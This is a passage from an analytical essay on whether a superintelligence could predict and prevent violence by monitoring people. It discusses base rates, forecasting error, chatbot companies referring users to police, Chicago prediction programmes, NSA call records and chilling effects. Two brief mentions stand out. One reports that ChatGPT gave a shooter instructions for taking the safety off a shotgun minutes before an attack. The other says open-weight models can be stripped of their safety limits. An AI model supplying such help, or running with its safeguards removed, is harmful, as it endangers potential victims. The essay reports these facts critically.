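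| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The share of the model's flags that are correct rises from one in 1,000 to two in three only because the group has changed. Killing, at 5 in 100,000, is half as common as suicide in the top row, so about one in 2,000 flags from an equally accurate model would be correct.

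The bottom row suggests that predicting violence is more feasible within a small, high-risk group. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 10% of people who have already seriously injured a partner will do so again within a year. A model with a ratio of only 10 would then be right about half the time it flagged someone. Forecasting works best in groups like this, and a system that looked only at them would not need to monitor everyone.

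Much higher reported accuracy often results from how researchers choose their subjects. In a case-control study, they assemble a group in which the outcome is common, perhaps half of the sample, which raises the share of correct flags. In one French study in the review, a quarter of the 390 emergency patients had self-harmed, and 97% of the flags were correct. In an American study that followed 3.6 million patients, 0.3% of the flags were correct. Anyone who claims to predict violence with 97% accuracy should therefore have to state what share of the test group was violent.

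The review has one extreme outlier, an American study of almost 3.8 million outpatients with a likelihood ratio of about 850. That is close to the imaginary superintelligence's ratio, while comparable outpatient studies had ratios between 11 and 13. Even if the figure is sound, six out of seven of the study's flags were wrong, and its forecasts missed 61% of the suicides.

The underlying research is weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. In another systematic review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) call the potential role of such models debated. Better research may produce better models, but the table shows that even a fivefold improvement in the likelihood ratio would leave 99.5% of flags wrong in the general population.

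### Learning error and chance

How much of this could a superintelligence fix? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide a forecaster's error into two parts. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts about a person, f(X) the forecast, and E(Y | X) the true average outcome among everyone with the same recorded facts. Then:

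E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E(Y | X))²] + E[(E(Y | X) − f(X))²]

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, which exists because people who look identical in the data turn out differently. The last term is the *learning error*, which exists because the forecaster has misjudged the average for people of that kind. A better method, more training cases or greater intelligence can remove learning error, but the irreducible error changes only if the forecaster gets different facts or forecasts a different outcome.

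To find out why the forecasts were wrong, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the American survey used in the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest's best model for predicting school grades at age 15 had an R² of only 0.19, and the researchers chose many of the children because it had predicted their grades badly. They use pseudonyms for all the children.

Charles's grades were predicted to be 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he reported 1.75. He was attending school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. Lola did much better than predicted, apparently because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school while her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, and her grandparents later took them both in. The survey had not recorded this support. At age nine, Hennessey answered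 in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative answer available, and it could not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out.

More monitoring would have helped with Lola and Hennessey, since the facts existed and somebody could have recorded them. It could not have helped with Charles when he was nine, because the move to the basement had not happened yet. These explanations come from hindsight, plenty of children with helpful neighbours get poor grades, and the study covers only one outcome. But the cases show that the word "irreducible" can mislead, because some of the error called irreducible comes from missing information that a forecaster could collect by watching people more closely. The rest is chance, as far as anyone can tell at the time.

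A superintelligence can therefore improve its forecasts by reasoning better or by collecting more data. Better reasoning can reduce learning error without new data, and the gain might be large, because more facts make learning harder. The grades contest supplied 12,942 facts about each child, and even if each were only a yes or no, the possible combinations would outnumber the atoms in the universe. Lundberg and colleagues doubt that any human expert knows which combinations matter, but a superintelligence might. To improve further, it would have to collect more data, until it reached the predictive ceiling. In the Dutch birth simulation, that ceiling was below a perfect score even for a forecaster that knew everything relevant.

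For killing, the highest accuracy that any forecaster could reach could be very low. Suppose that the 5 killings per 100,000 people come from 500 people, each of whom has a true 1% chance of killing someone in the coming year, depending on whether a particular quarrel happens on a particular night. A forecaster with no learning error would identify all 500 and give each of them exactly 1%. If it flagged them, 99% of its flags would be wrong, and a more intelligent forecaster with the same facts could do no better. The imagined system, which finds nearly all the killers by flagging about 105 people, could exist if nearly all the risk lay with those 105, at roughly 5% each. But for 99% of its flags to be right while it still found nearly all the killers, nearly all the killers would have to be close to certain to kill when the forecast is made. Nobody knows whether they are, though such certainty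 seems much more likely for planned killings than for fights.

Lundberg and colleagues suggest that very short horizons, such as a single day, may be an exception to the general unpredictability. A man who will kill tonight has often bought the weapon or made the threat by this morning. But part of this gain is lost because killings are so rare on any given day. If 5 in 100,000 people kill in a year, only about one in seven million kills on a given day. For half of its one-day flags to be right, the system would have to examine everyone 365 times a year and make only about 5 false flags per 100,000 people in that year. By then it would also be relying mostly on detection, and it would have to watch everyone continuously to know what they had done that morning.

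### Telling people what they will do

People can also respond to a forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that this makes some choices unpredictable even in principle. For example, a woman who wants above all to do the opposite of what a predictor expects will turn right if the predictor announces that she will turn left. Keeping the prediction secret may not help, because she might have the same data and computing power as the predictor, and could then work out the prediction and defy it. The argument doesn't rely on physical randomness or on any limit to what the predictor knows or can calculate.

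David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the woman have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what she will do, including the results of her own calculations, so it needs more time the more she calculates. She has to repeat all of the predictor's calculations to reproduce its prediction, so she also needs more time the more it calculates. For any woman there may be a predictor powerful enough to predict her, and for any predictor there may be a woman clever enough to outguess it, but it does not follow that both can succeed against each other.

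The reply seems right, and a person would clearly run out of time before a superintelligence did. But it rescues only secret forecasts, because the woman doesn't have to work out a forecast that has been announced. Rummens and Cuypers, two later philosophers who wrote on the same paradox, distinguish between a predictor outside the universe and one that is part of it. A monitoring system is part of the world it forecasts, and its flags lead to visits, arrests and rumours that change what people do next.

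People who defy a forecast of harm mostly help prevention. If officials tell a man that he is likely to attack his brother on Saturday, and he stays at home to prove them wrong, his brother is unhurt. But if the methods are open, a determined attacker can also learn which habits to change, and if they are secret, an innocent person has no way to answer the flag. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice required authorities to ensure that people can understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. A system that stayed accurate only by keeping its methods secret could not meet that requirement.

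### Checking forecasts that nobody allows to come true

Once officials act on the forecasts, they also lose the ability to check them, as Matsumi and Solove argued. The only errors that come to light are the killers whom the system missed. Nobody can calculate even the sensitivity without also knowing how many of the flagged people would have killed.

The problem gets worse if developers retrain the system on its own results. The new data will include many people who showed the warning signs but killed nobody because someone intervened, so a naive model will learn that the signs are harmless. If the developers instead count every flagged person as a killer who was stopped, the model will become more confident in its false alarms.

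Officials can test a system on old records before anyone acts on its forecasts, as the Dutch organisers did with births, without leaving anyone unprotected. But people change their behaviour once they know about a system, so the old results gradually stop applying. Officials could also compare killings before and after the launch, or introduce the system in some regions earlier than in others. If killings fell from 5 per 100,000 to almost none wherever the system operated, that would be strong evidence that it worked, and officials could roughly estimate the share of flags that were right. They still could not determine whether the flag on any particular man was right.

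The most direct test is to leave some flagged people alone. In the country of 60 million adults, the system flags about 63,000 people a year. If officials chose 1% of them at random and did nothing, they would expect about 30 of those 630 people to kill someone. That would be enough to distinguish a system that is right 5% of the time from one that is right 50%. But officials would be letting about 30 people die, and no government could defend that to the victims' families.

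Without such a test, officials tend to rely on success stories. The European Commission supported the passenger scheme with thirteen case studies from member states. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, answered that the cases could not show in general that the scheme was necessary and proportionate, because their details had not been made available. Even fully documented cases would cover only the correct flags, with no count of the wrong ones. A superintelligence could perhaps estimate its own accuracy better than any outsider, but the public would then have to trust the forecaster's own account of its accuracy.

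### Forecasting by simulating people

One way to forecast what a person will do is to simulate that person in detail. In "Nonperson Predicates" (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be a person, with experiences that matter morally. He proposed looking for a test that could certify some computations as definitely not people, so that an AI could run only those. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he warns that an AI might create and then destroy vast numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology.

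Forecasts of violence would be an especially bad case. To estimate a small probability, the system would have to run each simulation many times. With 1,000 runs per person, and 5 killings per 100,000 people in each run, it would simulate 1,000 killings for every real one it was meant to prevent. It might also have to simulate the victims in as much detail as the killers.

This objection is serious only if a computation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute, and if useful forecasts need that much detail. Current forecasts do not. The best models of Dutch births were sets of decision trees, which nobody supposes have experiences. If chance sets a low limit on accuracy anyway, a superintelligence could probably reach it with something much cruder than a simulated mind. The objection would become pressing only if the last improvements in accuracy required simulation at that level of detail.

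### Mild responses to a flag

How much a wrong flag matters depends on what follows it. With 100 wrong flags for every 5 right ones, sending everyone flagged to prison would be a grave injustice. Sending a social worker on a friendly visit instead would mean about 20 unnecessary visits for each future killer reached, and some of those visits might do good anyway. Doctors accept similar odds when they can follow an unreliable test with a cheap, safe one.

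The suicide research gives this reply some support. In one of the studies that Spittal and colleagues discuss, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic that can telephone only one patient in twenty would therefore reach many more of the people at risk of suicide by using the scores than by choosing patients at random. Spittal and colleagues also cite a simulation in which active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective under some conditions. Their objection is strongest against expensive treatment such as psychiatric admission, most of which would go to the wrong people. But about half of the patients who died were outside the top 5%, so they would not have received a call.

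Mild responses can therefore make poor forecasts worth using, if they stay mild and prevent violence. Each wrong flag does less harm, but the amount of monitoring stays the same, because the system must still examine 100,000 people to decide which 105 to visit. According to the journal eucrim, the Commission argued that the passenger scheme does not impinge on genuine travellers because only a small fraction of travellers' data went to law enforcement. This treats the computer's examination of everyone else as no intrusion. The Court of Justice held instead that giving the data to a public authority interferes with people's rights whether or not it inconveniences them.

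Better forecasts would not change this. A perfect system would flag the right 5 people in 100,000, but it would still have examined the other 99,995. If it became perfect by collecting the facts that the survey missed about Lola and Hennessey, it would have examined them more closely than a less accurate system would.

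## Counting the harm that forecasts prevent

A correct flag saves nobody by itself. For a system to prevent an attack, five things have to happen:

1. The system has data that reveal what the person will do or is planning.
2. It flags the person.
3. A reviewer decides that the flag is worth acting on.
4. Someone with the power to intervene does so before the attack.
5. The intervention stops the attack, and doesn't merely delay it or move it elsewhere.

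Let p₁ to p₅ be the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. Then:

Share of attacks prevented = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every step works 80% of the time, the system stops only 33% of attacks, and a relative or a police officer would have stopped some of those anyway. But in the imaginary country of 60 million adults and 3,000 killings a year, 33% is still about 980 killings. A supporter of monitoring could therefore accept a high failure rate, so it matters how often the steps work in practice.

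The best current evidence comes from chatbots. The companies that run them already examine huge numbers of private conversations, and some users tell a chatbot things they would never write on a questionnaire.

### How OpenAI looks for violence

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company that makes ChatGPT works in four stages:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse what users write and do, and flag signs of harm or of broken rules.
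2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it.
3. In a small subset of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

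Most of this is detection, but the risk assessment also contains a forecast, because OpenAI accepts that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Eight months earlier, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a simpler process. A small team reviewed users who were planning to harm others, and OpenAI said it "may" refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

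The scanning finds nothing if the attacker plans somewhere else. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use technology. He told a British public inquiry that people can download open-weight models and remove the safety limits, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. These models run on people's own computers, so no company sees the conversations.

Volume is a problem for the reviewers. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If a classifier wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000 each week, the staff would receive the conversations of 12,000 harmless people weekly.

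A warning sign can also appear too late for anyone to act on it. Mother Jones describes chat logs, obtained by a local television station, from the man accused of shooting people at Florida State University in April 2025. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, and it gave him instructions. No human reviewer could have read that message, called the police and got an officer to the campus in three minutes. In earlier conversations, he had expressed suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. An earlier referral would have had to rely on those messages, each of which has innocent explanations.

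### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones reports that staff debated whether to notify the police, and that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of credible and imminent risk. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and died by suicide.

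On 21 September 2026 the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) sets out their eight claims. The main one is that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the leadership refused. That claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. No court has applied that duty to an AI company or tested any of the factual claims.

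OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it banned the account. But Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, and Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that the company would refer the same account under its current rules. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the British inquiry that the account had not met the threshold at the time and that the referral process has since improved.

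On these facts, the first two steps of the chain worked and the third failed, but that doesn't establish that a referral would have saved anyone. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, the province asserts that one call to the RCMP "could" have prevented the tragedy. For that to be true, the police would have had to take some action in the summer of 2025 that was still effective in February 2026.

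Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the same person. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* lists earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms among the unanswered questions. The chat might have led officers to take away any guns in the house, or they might have filed it without acting on it. The RCMP's investigation and a coroner's inquest may show which is more likely, and will probably reveal more about the value of scanning than the lawsuit does.

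Banning the account was also an intervention, but an odd one, because a ban that works as intended sends the user elsewhere, where nobody who saw the warning signs is watching. The province alleges that this user regained access to ChatGPT after the ban, which would have given OpenAI a second chance to notice her.

Lawyers for the victims' families offer a less flattering explanation for OpenAI's silence: "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI's motive is for a court to establish. But suppose that 2,000 users had written similar things, that OpenAI had reported them all, and that one of them was going to attack a school. Then 99.95% of the reports would have been false alarms. If each report led to one police visit, and the visit to the future attacker saved eight lives, the police would have made 250 visits for every life saved. Many people would find that acceptable,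 at least if the visits were friendly.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and claimed that the referrals were helping to foil violent plots. The French site Developpez reproduces the announcement in *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

The claim may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI is able to publish exact counts, since its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports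 in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data.

With 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals a quarter is roughly one for every 6 million users, so very few people get a police visit because of the scanning. The false positive rate is unknown because nobody has reported how many of the 200 were dangerous. The ratio also leaves out the people whose conversations staff read and then dismissed, who must be far more numerous, and it doesn't measure how many attackers the system missed.

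If ChatGPT's users kill at the illustrative rate of 5 per 100,000 a year, roughly 15,000 of them will kill somebody in any quarter. Even if every referral concerned a different future killer, 200 referrals would reach only about 1.3% of them. Most of the 15,000 presumably never mention it to a chatbot, so the low percentage is no criticism of OpenAI's reviewers. But a system with a threshold this high can prevent only a small share of all killings. Its benefit has to come mainly from cases in which somebody spells out a plan, or from stopping an occasional attack with many victims.

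OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo notes, it has not committed to any particular statistics. The most informative statistic might come from cases that are already known, and collecting it wouldn't require leaving anyone unprotected. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or commit violence, with over 70 deaths, as Novinky.cz reported in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). For each case, the company could state whether its systems flagged the account beforehand and what the staff did next. That would give a first estimate of sensitivity among attackers who used a chatbot, though a list of killings leaves out the attacks that somebody stopped.

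### The Zhou case

OpenAI's most persuasive known success is the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described a plan to wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she turned him down. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* reports that the FBI gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and that deputies arrested him six days later.

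Zhou had also been contacting the woman from a new number each time she blocked him, and some of his messages were threatening. She was afraid of him and at first did not report it, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. So the police had not known about the threat, and they acted once they did. Deputies checked on the woman before arresting Zhou on 29 May. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, among other charges. The judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a felony conviction, and sentenced him to eight years of probation. He must wear an electronic monitor for two years, accept treatment, and stay away from the woman and from guns.

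It is less clear that he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT that he owned firearms, but his lawyer says that he owned none and is not a violent man, as IBTimes UK reports in *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*. The first messages dated from March, and if "this month" meant March, the deadline had passed almost two months before the sheriff's office heard of him. The referral very plausibly interrupted the stalking, which was already a serious harm, and reduced the risk of something much worse. The woman had screenshots of his threats on her own phone, so an earlier report from her might have achieved the same without scanning, but she hadn't made one, and frightened people often don't report threats.

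Rijo describes a second case that OpenAI cites. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's report reached Brazil's Ministry of Justice through the FBI. The man spent 54 days in custody and is not allowed near his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI passed on his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, without which nobody can judge the tone of the conversation. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the man was serious, but if he wasn't, an innocent man was held in custody and lost contact with his son.

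If one in ten of the 200 people OpenAI refers each quarter would have attacked somebody, and the police stop all of them, the referrals prevent 20 attacks a quarter, or 80 a year, worldwide. This estimate is very rough because both assumptions are guesses, and the second is probably generous.

### Threats made to Claude

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, also refers users. News reports describe four cases from the second half of 2026:

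| Place | What the user reportedly wrote | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, Texas | Queries on 11 August about shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrested a 22-year-old man for making a terroristic threat |
| San Francisco, California | A threat on 14 August against Anthropic's chief executive, and a claim to have bought a rifle | Made no arrest |
| Lee County, Florida | A statement on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office | Arrested her on a felony charge |
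| Namyangju, South Korea | A threat on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Searched his home on 2 December |

The Florida woman described the conversation as a diary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, she allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day, and Anthropic's review team went to the police. If the gun exists and she meant what she wrote, the situation was dangerous and the review team judged it correctly. The charge doesn't establish that she was dangerous. As Business Today explains, the Florida statute makes it a crime to send or post a threat in a way that lets another person view it. The prosecution doesn't have to show that she would have carried out the threat. And if she thought she was writing a diary, the other person who viewed it may have been Anthropic's reviewer, so the monitoring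 may have supplied part of the offence.

The South Korean man's case looks like a false alarm. The man, who was in his 40s, told police that he had been annoyed by Claude's answers and was swearing at it as a joke. Anthropic passed his message and user details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. A tactical unit stood by while officers searched his flat, where they found no explosives. AFP's report in the Straits Times, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, says the police closed the case, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) says they were still considering charges.

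Eight days passed between his message and the search. If he had been a bomber, he would have had plenty of time to post a parcel. Part of the delay arose because the warning had to go from a Californian company through two countries' police forces, and the Korean officers then had to trace an internet address to find him.

After a bomb threat, it is reasonable to accept the risk of a search that finds nothing, but nobody can tell how often the companies are right to refer someone. Anthropic has not explained which criteria led it to refer the man, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. News outlets also tend to hear about referrals that end in an arrest or a raid. A referral that an officer reads and ignores goes unreported, whether the person was joking or intended to kill.

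### Southport: when the authorities already knew

The British inquiry at which OpenAI testified concerns an attack in July 2024, when a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England, and tried to murder ten other people. The state's own files already contained at least as much warning as any chatbot company could have given. The Home Secretary summarised the inquiry's first findings to Parliament in the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026). Police had answered five calls to his home and had been called when he was carrying a knife in public. He had a conviction for a violent assault and had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's programme against radicalisation.

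None of the agencies understood how dangerous he was, and each assumed that another was responsible. The police should have passed him to Channel, a panel that assesses people like him and manages the risk, but officials decided he was unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology. They looked at each referral separately when they should have treated the referrals together as evidence of a growing risk.

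So the state knew plenty about this boy but failed to act on it. His case weakens the argument that more data prevents more attacks, but it supports a more modest use of AI. A system that only put the five calls, the knife, the assault and the three referrals on one page might have made the danger obvious. It would have had to examine only people already known to the authorities for violence or worrying behaviour.

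Far more reports could make the same failure more likely. YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, told the inquiry that referring every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical, as LBC reports in *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's lawyer was openly sceptical, and YouTube has an interest in not having to report anything. A superintelligence could sort the reports before the police saw them, but officers would still need to take responsibility for the people named in them.

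### Two lists in Chicago

Chicago has tested the effect of giving officers such a list. In 2013 its police department drew up the Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model relied on arrest records, especially on whether people had been arrested alongside others who were later murdered.

Jessica Saunders and her colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They found that the list had not changed the city's homicide trend. They also compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and her colleagues suspected that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened.

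Between March 2013 and March 2014, 405 people were murdered in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. The murder rate among the 426 people listed was nearly 50 times the city's, though three deaths are too few for a precise figure. The list therefore included people in real danger, but it left out more than 99% of the victims, so even a perfect intervention for everyone on it would have saved only three lives. There was hardly any intervention, and commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do about them.

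Better forecasts came later. In the 2022 working paper *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Sara Heller and colleagues trained a model on the arrest and victimisation records of almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot over the next 18 months. Shootings are much harder to overlook than assaults. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

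This result is much better than any in the suicide research, and it required no private messages or location data. But the forecast still missed most of the harm. The figures imply that about one in 1,000 Chicagoans, or some 2,700 people, were shot in that time, and the 65 victims among the top 500 were about 2.4% of them.

Predicting who will be shot, rather than who will shoot, also avoids accusing anyone. If the forecast is wrong, someone has been offered help he didn't need. Many of the people at highest risk of being shot are also at high risk of shooting somebody, so help for the first group also reaches part of the second.

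READI Chicago offered that help, and its evaluators could measure the effect properly because they assigned men to it at random. The trial covered 2,456 men. An algorithm much like Heller's picked some of them, outreach workers who knew them picked others, and others were picked as they left jail or prison. About half were offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, and 55% of those started it. The forecasts were good, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months.

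Prevention was harder than prediction. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Monica Bhatt and colleagues found no statistically significant change in their main outcome, an index of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but a fall that large could plausibly be chance given the number of outcomes tested. Among men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%, and both results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Most of this gain came from men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. Outreach workers probably know things that aren't in police records, such as whether a man is ready to change his life.

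In the first Chicago project, the police had a fair idea of who was in danger but no plan for helping them. The second project had a serious plan that took a lot of money and effort per man, but it had clear benefits for only some of the men. Reading residents' private messages would not have fixed the main problem in either project.

### Telephone records after 2001

Supporters of monitoring might object that street violence is the wrong test. Terrorists plan in secret and leave few police records, so finding them may require data on everyone. The United States tried this after the attacks of September 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started from a suspicious number and could trace its contacts up to three steps away. If each number had 75 new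 contacts, a single search could reach over 420,000 numbers.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, published its findings on the programme. It examined a dozen cases that officials had presented as successes and found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. The Board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. Over seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

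Where the records were useful, they mostly gave investigators extra leads on suspects they already knew about, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Ruling out an American connection has some value because it frees agents for other work. But investigators could often have got the same information by asking telephone companies about particular suspects.

Defenders of the programme argued that it would have caught one of the September 2001 hijackers, who called a known terrorist safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board replied that the government already had ways to trace those calls, and that the main failure was that agencies did not share what they knew about him. A similar failure occurred in Southport 23 years later.

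A programme meant to stop rare attacks could go seven years without a success and still be worthwhile. If it would stop one major attack every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so preventing one such attack in a decade would be worth a great deal. Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme, partly because they thought it could be valuable as a kind of insurance. But the majority had more evidence than the lack of successes. The Board had examined how the records contributed to real investigations and found that they mostly repeated what targeted requests could supply.

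The finding is also a limited guide to what a superintelligence could do. Call records don't contain plans, and the analysts searched outwards from people they already suspected. A system that understood the content of every call might find plots that the NSA could not.

### What greater intelligence could repair

A superintelligence would help most with the first three steps of the chain. It could spot a plan spread over many conversations, read each one in context, and rank the cases so well that human reviewers rarely wasted their time. In the example with an 80% chance at every step, making the first three perfect would raise the share of attacks prevented from 33% to 64%. That would save about 940 more lives a year in the country of 60 million adults.

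The last two steps then limit how many attacks the system can prevent. If officers reach only half of the flagged people in time, and only half of what they do works, the system prevents at most 25% of attacks, however accurate its forecasts are. The Southport and Chicago cases suggest that such figures may not be too pessimistic. Ordinary funding and organisation could fix some of this, for example by providing enough outreach workers or making someone clearly responsible for each case. Better information about which interventions work would also help.

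Letting the system intervene by itself would raise those numbers faster. It could freeze a man's bank card before he buys a gun, lock his car, or keep him talking until he calms down. It would act within seconds, whereas the warning about the Korean bomb threat took eight days to lead to a search. A supporter who wants the full benefit of the forecasts will find this hard to resist, because without it much of the system's information goes to waste. But automatic intervention would also make the domination that comes with monitoring far more complete.

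## Counting what being watched costs

In the hypothetical country of 60 million adults, 3,000 people would kill someone in a given year, and the system would also watch the other 59,997,000. False flags would harm some of them. Monitoring could still harm the rest, because they may censor themselves, trust one another less, stop asking for help, or suffer if someone later uses their data for another purpose. Researchers have measured self-censorship and trust with some care. The evidence on seeking help is thinner, and the evidence on misuse comes mostly from individual cases.

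### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the NSA was monitoring the internet. Reading about terrorism remained legal, so if people suddenly did less of it, the most likely reason would be that they now knew about the monitoring.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a change on Wikipedia by tracking monthly views of 48 articles on topics related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Views fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures, according to *Chilling Effects* (Citizen Lab, 2016), a summary by the Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow. They fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. Penney also found that the longer-term trend worsened, which he took as a sign of more than a brief scare.

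Other events can distort a before-and-after comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high just before the disclosures and then returned to normal. But a general loss of interest wouldn't explain why the most sensitive articles lost the most views. The study also counts views rather than people, so a reader who gave up on a subject looks the same in the data as one who read about it somewhere more private.

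Future attackers are so rare that nearly all the missing readers must have been harmless people, such as students, worried parents and voters trying to understand their government's foreign policy. A supporter of monitoring might still welcome part of the fall, since some of the missing readers could have been planning an attack.

The same effect could be larger among chatbot users than among Wikipedia readers, because they have more to hide, or smaller, because many may not know that anybody can read their messages. The Florida woman who treated Claude as a diary apparently didn't expect a reader. OpenAI could measure the effect by repeating Penney's comparison on its own logs. It could count how often users raised sensitive subjects, such as violent thoughts or a frightening partner, before and after it disclosed its police referrals in August 2025. It could then compare the change with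 that for harmless subjects such as cooking.

### What the Stasi left behind

Wikipedia readers had only learned that someone might be watching, whereas East Germans lived for decades with the Stasi, a secret police force that recruited informers among people's colleagues, neighbours and friends. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places that had more informers still differed from those with fewer after German reunification in 1990.

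Simply comparing counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared places near internal administrative borders, where neighbouring counties should be similar in most respects but the density of informers differed. They combined this with an instrumental variable, which in outline works in two steps:

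1. Estimate how many informers each county would have had because of the way the Stasi was organised, leaving aside anything about the people who lived there.
2. Test whether counties with a higher estimate had less trust, lower incomes or more unemployment after reunification.

Lichter and colleagues found that more spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions, as well as lower incomes, a higher risk of unemployment and less self-employment. A working-paper version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also reports that people in heavily monitored counties took less part in social life and that more of them moved away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

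The method works only if the Stasi's organisation affected trust solely through spying. If the same administrative borders also separated better-run districts from worse-run ones, for example, some of the difference in trust would have another cause. Migration also complicates the result, because the people who left may have been more trusting or enterprising than those who stayed. No part of East Germany was free of informers, so the study measures the effect of more spying compared with less.

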